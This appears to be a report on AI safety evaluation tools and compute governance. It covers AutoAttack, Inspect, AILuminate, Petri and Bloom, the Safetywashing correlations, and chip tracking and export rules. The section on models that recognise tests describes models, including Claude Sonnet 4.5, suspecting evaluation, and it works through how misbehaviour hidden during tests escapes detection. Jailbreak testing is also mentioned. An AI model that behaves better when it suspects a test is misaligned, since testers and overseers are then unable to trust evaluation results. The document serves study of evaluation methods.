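A weak attack makes a defence look strong. For example, a model can be so confident that the gradient rounds to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a model with this problem. A version of the usual attack left its accuracy at 79.7%, but a combination of attacks cut it to 40.2%.

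AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the model as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein used it to re-test 49 models from recent papers, excluding defences that rely on randomness. Of these, 48 scored lower than reported, 13 by more than 10 percentage points and 8 by more than 30. One CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.5%. The model that scored highest under AutoAttack, at 59.5%, had a reported score of only 62.5%, so the published scores had misled researchers about which ideas worked best.

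*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard based on the AutoAttack test. The maintainers run the test themselves, so researchers can't choose an easy attack for their own defence. They exclude three kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't judge reliably, including those with random components. The exclusions make the scores more trustworthy but could discourage research on those designs.

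AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. It measured one model's accuracy under attack at 18.5%, far below the 52.4% its developers had reported, but repeating one of the four attacks from 30 random starting points lowered the figure to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues then added an automatic warning for similar cases. They also invite outsiders to try their own attacks, and they publish the new result if it is lower than AutoAttack's.

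Researchers adopted AutoAttack. The 2021 revision of *RobustBench* covered more than 120 evaluations, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which studies a different problem, calls AutoAttack a popular benchmark and uses it. Robustness also improved. The best CIFAR-10 score on the RobustBench leaderboard was 66.6% in 2021, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best score of 75.3% among 98 models, the newest from 2024.

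Even that model gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. It gets 93.6% of unaltered images right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement AutoAttack caused. The best defences in 2021 were still forms of adversarial training, an older method that trains a model on altered images. Some of the gains came from extra training data. The test's clearer effect was to show researchers which defences didn't work. Croce and colleagues add that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use, where attackers may not limit themselves to tiny changes.

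### Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute released *Inspect*, its free framework for testing language models, in 2024. The documentation divides a test into three parts. A dataset holds the prompts and the right answers or grading instructions. A solver controls how the model produces its answer, for example by asking it to reason first or giving it tools. A scorer marks the result by comparing text or by asking a model to grade it.

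In one example from Inspect's documentation, Hannah moves a sweater after Noah has left, and the model must predict where Hannah will look for it. The solver prompts the model to reason step by step, answer, criticise its own answer and try again. The scorer then uses a model to grade the final answer. To run the same test on another company's model, the user changes the model's name in the command. Inspect can also put an agent in a sandbox, where it can run programs without damaging the tester's computer.

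The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute created a public collection of tests for Inspect. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes more than 70 tests in nine categories. The download page for AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists more than 200. Many of the tests measure ability in areas such as mathematics and coding. Only two of the nine categories in the 2025 paper, cybersecurity and safeguards, were mainly about safety. Those two include AgentHarm, which checks whether an agent will carry out harmful requests.

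The maintainers check a new test by running leading models on part of it and comparing the scores with published ones. They investigate differences of more than 5%, which are fairly common because papers often leave out settings. Volunteers who can't afford to run the full dataset use a random sample that costs at most $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the questions, so their checks can miss rare faults.

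Inspect's logs also allow more precise comparisons between models because they record results for each question, which most published tables leave out. Suppose model A gets 80% of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 78%. If the scores are treated as independent, A's 2-point lead has a margin of error of 3.6 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose both models were right or both wrong on 940 questions, only A was right on 40, and only B was right on 20. Accounting for this overlap reduces the margin of error to 1.5 points, so A's lead is probably real.

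Inspect has spread well beyond AISI. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) reports on a talk in which Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, said AISI used it for nearly all of its automated evaluations. He also named Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the developers of Grok as users, but did not say how much of their testing they do with it. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, moved from its own software to Inspect in January 2026. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, also runs on Inspect.

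Even so, no single tool dominates. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used Inspect to test agents and OpenCompass, a Chinese framework, to test coding, mathematics and general knowledge. François and colleagues found that safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, which makes them more expensive to use.

### AILuminate and automated auditors

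Inspect lets users choose which tests to run. MLCommons, an industry consortium known for its tests of chip speed, instead publishes a fixed safety test called AILuminate. Released in December 2024, it has about 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. A group of AI models judges the replies. The system's grade, from "poor" to "excellent", depends mostly on how often it gives unsafe answers compared with a set of reference models.

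No system earned "excellent" at the launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models got "very good" and OpenAI's GPT-4o got "good". In October 2025 MLCommons released a preliminary version that adds jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Safety scores for text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. The ordinary grade is therefore a weak measure of how a system handles deliberate misuse.

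Anthropic has released tools that automate much of the work of writing a test. To use Petri, released in October 2025, a researcher writes a few sentences describing a situation, such as an assistant discovering fraud at the company it works for. An AI auditor then plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the model being tested calls. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviours such as deception. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 such descriptions. Petri runs on Inspect, and AISI used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

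Bloom, which followed in December 2025, starts from a single behaviour, such as flattery, and generates many situations to measure how often it occurs. Anthropic updated Petri in January 2026 with more scenarios and a step to make them more realistic. With these tools, looking for unexpected behaviour takes much less work. But their scores depend on the models that act as auditor and judge, so two teams can compare results only if they use the same auditor and judge.

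### Whether safety tests measure safety

A test can give comparable scores but measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They combined 12 tests of general ability into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the same order, −1 means the reverse, and 0 means no relation.

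| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
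| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The first three safety tests in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as tests of general ability correlated with each other, which was 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the benchmarks they examined. A company could train a larger model, get better scores on these tests and present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

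The choice of formula can decide what a test measures. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds calibration error to a penalty for uncertain answers. In simplified form, a model that is always 80% confident and is right 90% of the time scores (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. A model that is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Judged by the Brier score, the more accurate model therefore looks better calibrated than it is. On language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

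A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit, whatever the cause. But a high correlation does suggest that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve or will make worse. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, and with only 26 models, values between roughly −0.4 and 0.4 could easily be due to chance. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have changed their safety training since.

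Ren and colleagues recommend that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. A shared tool could do this automatically, because it can run safety and capability tests on the same models. Warnings in a paper seem to work less well. The designers of BBQ, a test of social bias, included some questions only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind has presented results on them as a measure of safety.

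### Models that recognise tests

Standard tests rely on a model behaving the same way in a test as in real use. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. If shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That September, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of its automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

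Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of tests.

Public tools may make it easier for models to recognise tests, because their prompts can end up in training data and a popular format is easier to recognise than an unfamiliar one. Secret prompts, like those in AILuminate, make memorisation less likely but may still look like a test. More realistic scenarios, like those in the newer version of Petri, may delay recognition, but models are also getting better at spotting tests. Researchers with access to a model's activations can try to suppress its awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model, whichever evaluation tool they use.

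### Shared blind spots

If every company uses the same test, they can all miss the same fault. Suppose five companies' models share a fault, and each test has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that no company finds the fault is 30% if they share one test, but only about 0.2% (0.3⁵) if they design their tests independently. Separate teams often make similar mistakes, so the true difference is smaller.

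Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own collection, warning that it could create "evaluation monocultures" and spread errors across the field. Developers can also tailor their models to a popular test. Biderman and colleagues report that people trained models to match the format of Hugging Face's leaderboard, even the characters that separate its questions, without making the models any more capable.

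*RobustBench* offers a partial answer by treating the standard test as a minimum and rewarding outsiders who find a stronger attack. Inspect's users can also add their own tests, and a correction to a shared test reaches everyone who installs the update. But this works only if some people keep designing new tests, and they have less reason to when a large library of ready-made tests is available.

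### What standard tools have changed

Shared tools have improved the comparability of results more than anything else. AutoAttack replaced dozens of incompatible claims about defences with results on a single scale, which changed how the defences ranked. The evaluation harness and Inspect have made results for language models easier to compare in a similar way, provided that people report the version and settings they used.

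The amount of testing has probably increased too. Inspect's collection of tests has nearly tripled since mid-2025, and a small team can now run tests that once took weeks to program. But the number of tests available doesn't show how many a company runs before it releases a model, or whether anyone acts on the results.

There is much less evidence that shared tools have changed release decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Testing can therefore affect how a company releases a model, but these companies relied largely on their own tests and on outside experts, so the safeguards can't clearly be attributed to any shared tool. No leading developer appears to have publicly cancelled a release because of a poor AILuminate grade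 or Petri score.

AutoAttack spread among researchers who need reviewers to accept their papers, and reviewers can ask for the standard test. AI companies generally don't need similar approval to release a model. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of these commitments are voluntary, so each company usually decides which tests to run and how bad a result must be to stop a release.

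## Safety conditions built into chips and cloud services

Companies need thousands of accelerators to train a large AI model, so a government or chipmaker that controls the supply of those chips can attach safety conditions to them and refuse anyone who won't comply. Shared tests are easier to avoid, because a company can ignore them and still release its model.

### Why chips are a practical point of control

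Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers need data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power depends on scarce physical objects. Anyone with access to a dataset or a finished model can copy it in hours, while making a leading chip takes a factory that costs billions of dollars. Chips can also be counted, so an inspector who knows how many a company has had, and for how long, can work out the largest model it could have trained.

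Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A rule that binds these three companies affects almost everyone who trains a large model.

Sastry and colleagues describe how a government could use control over chips to find out who is training large models, direct chips towards uses it favours (as programmes that give computing power to safety researchers do), or enforce rules by withholding chips. They warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommend exempting small amounts of computing.

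### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a question:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker put there, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock.

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. If a chip's reply to a server's message arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,500 km of the server. Light moves about a third more slowly in optical fibre, and cables rarely run straight, so the chip is usually much closer.

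How much a chip's response time reveals about its location depends on where the server is. Southern China is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 10-millisecond response to a server in Singapore rules out mainland China. The same response time to a server in Hanoi doesn't rule it out, because Hanoi is close to the Chinese border. A slow response is inconclusive, because a busy network can delay a signal from a nearby chip.

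Technology for locating chips is already in use. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a program that data centres could choose to install to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), it covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays. Nvidia sells millions of GPUs each year, so the program covers only a small share of them. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to an error of roughly 0.2 milliseconds in a signal's round-trip time. This accuracy is enough to tell Singapore from China but not to identify a building.

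### Proving what software a chip runs

Attestation lets an outsider check which software a chip is running. As the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of its internal software, a short number that changes completely if even one character of the software changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key, and the outsider compares the fingerprint with a published list of approved versions.

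Nvidia has sold GPUs that can attest to their own software since the H100. This feature is mainly meant to assure customers that a cloud company can't read their data. Using attestation to show regulators that a developer is following rules is still only a proposal. It would need to cover the training program and the ordinary processors that run it, as well as the GPU's own software. Even then, it would identify the program without showing that the resulting model was safe.

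### Records that could verify a claim about training

If a company says it has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the simplest check is to add up its chip-hours. An H100's top 16-bit speed is 990 trillion operations a second. If records from all the company's H100s show 5 million chip-hours in a year, the chips could have done at most about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the claim must be true for that year.

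In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check what a company with many chips had used them for. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights it held. The company would keep its training data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. An inspector would then rerun a few short stretches of the training to check that each led from one saved copy to the next and that the copies matched the chips' fingerprints. The fingerprints would not reveal the weights.

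The inspector would need to examine only a random sample of the chips. If a company has 100,000 chips and used 10,000 of them for an undeclared model, the chance that 50 chips picked at random include none of the 10,000 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips and that the chips' records are accurate.

Researchers have tested parts of this idea on small language models, but no chip on sale keeps such records for inspectors. Reruns also don't match the original exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. An inspector therefore has to decide how much difference to allow.

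### Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud providers can check customers without any new technology, and American law now requires some foreign data centres to do so. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and took effect on 19 November 2026. It closes a gap in the export controls, which required Chinese companies to have a licence to receive advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips in another country. The bureau says it wants to stop them training advanced models this way.

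The operator of a data centre covered by the rule must find out who its customers are and who ultimately owns them. It needs a licence to give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. Services that only recommend products or posts are exempt. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance". Linked data centres that work as one share a single limit. Operators of data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

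The unit combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which comes to 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s. At the 400 trillion operations a second that a chip might sustain in real training, they would need:

| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
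| The larger Llama 3 model of April 2024 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 8 months |
| A run ten times the size of 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | about 10 years |

The rule allows a good deal of research but not the training of a leading model. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt from this requirement.

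The rule's summary doesn't mention the White House accord of September 2026, in which AI companies made voluntary commitments. The visible link between the two is the term "Super Intelligence", which the rule uses wherever earlier rules used "Artificial Intelligence", citing an executive order for the change.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of policy

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. It would make location checks or something similar a condition of export. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, written legal declarations and location trackers as possible methods. The office estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security would need only ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million by 2031, which suggests that companies would do most of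 the checking.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text and criticises its deadlines. The Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require a basic mechanism, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, so the stronger mechanisms might not be in place until the end of 2030. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text allows "periodic" inspections when surprise visits would work better. By 9 December, the act was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days, according to *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026).

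Nvidia's public position changed as the vote approached. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, later said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this.

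On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in the Senate, and it gave no starting date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free.

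Nvidia has reportedly begun to use its control of chip supply in other ways too. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that neoclouds must tell Nvidia who their customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before they get any chips. Demand exceeds supply, so a neocloud that refuses may fall behind its rivals.

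In under a year, Nvidia went from offering its Fleet Intelligence tool to saying that some customers must use it. The company could have done this earlier but lacked a strong enough reason, and it acted only when Congress was close to legislating.

### Objections

Any new function in a chip might contain a flaw that attackers could use, and a flaw in hardware is hard to repair once millions of chips are in use. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, made this argument in August 2025 against putting back doors or "kill switches" in chips. The argument is convincing for a switch that turns a chip off remotely, but weaker for location checks, which only need the chip to respond to a query using a key that recent chips already have. It does not apply to on-site audits, because they add nothing to the chip.

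Foreign customers may also see these checks as American surveillance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip could be tracked or shut down from abroad, and Nvidia denied that the chip had a back door. A location check shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, whereas usage records and customer lists could expose a company's plans. Shavit's fingerprints reduce this problem for usage records, but customers would still have to trust whoever holds the customer lists.

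Some customers would rather avoid such conditions. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, and quotes the reaction that this "will definitely hurt business". Supporters of the Chip Security Act expect tracking to help sales in the long run. The *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) argues that if the government can detect smuggling, it can relax other controls and allow larger shipments to friendly countries. The November rule instead tightened controls for five countries, though it came before any tracking requirement.

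The Chip Security Act covers advanced chips whoever designs them, so buyers who switched from Nvidia to Google's TPUs would still face its requirements. They could avoid them by switching to Chinese chips, and strict conditions give them a reason to do so. This brings Huawei more customers and more programmers who write kernels for its chips. But China was already developing its own chips because of earlier export controls, so tracking probably has little extra effect there. It matters more in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, where buyers still have a choice. For now, the main limit on that choice is how many advanced chips Chinese factories can make.

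Better algorithms are the most serious long-term problem. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, the computing power needed falls to an eighth in two years. A model that would take 760 H100s ten years to train today would then take them about 16 months, and the limit of 12 million units would no longer prevent its training. Bengio and colleagues add that progress increasingly comes from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which a limit on the size of the initial training may not cover.

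Better algorithms also benefit companies with more chips, so these companies will usually reach a new and possibly dangerous ability first, and smaller groups will follow later. Controls on chips can't permanently stop others from gaining that ability, but they might give governments a year or two to prepare. Some newer techniques also have a model do much more calculation for each answer, so running such models at scale still requires a lot of chips.

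### Who may train, and how they train

These measures mostly determine who can have large amounts of computing power and where. A student in London who rents eight H100s will not notice them, and even a Chinese company renting the same number abroad would use only about 1% of the November rule's limit. However, a Brazilian university that wants to buy advanced chips may have to wait for its supplier to get a licence.

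Restrictions on chips can change how people do research, though not necessarily in the direction their designers wanted. American export rules once led Nvidia to sell China the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them, and its engineers wrote low-level code to keep the chips busy while data moved between them. The restriction encouraged research on efficiency, which makes limits on computing power less effective.

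None of these measures requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights or publish its faults. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast said the purpose of the act, which the committee approved, was to keep chips from the Chinese military. The November rule comes closer to safety, because it names weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the dangers of advanced models. But it tries to reduce those dangers by limiting who can train such models, and an American company can train a model of any size without meeting any of the rule's conditions.

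The European Union's AI Act ties safety practice to computing power. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk" and requires its developer to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The rule doesn't depend on special chips, and regulators rely largely on developers to report how much computing power they used. Regulators could check those reports against usage records. Attestation could show that the model a company offers to customers is the same one it tested.

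A government could go further and refuse chips to any developer that had not run the required tests. This would force developers to test, since nobody can copy an H100 and remove the condition. But it would only ensure that the tests were run. If they mostly measured capability, or if models detected the tests and behaved better during them, every developer would comply and the models might be no safer.
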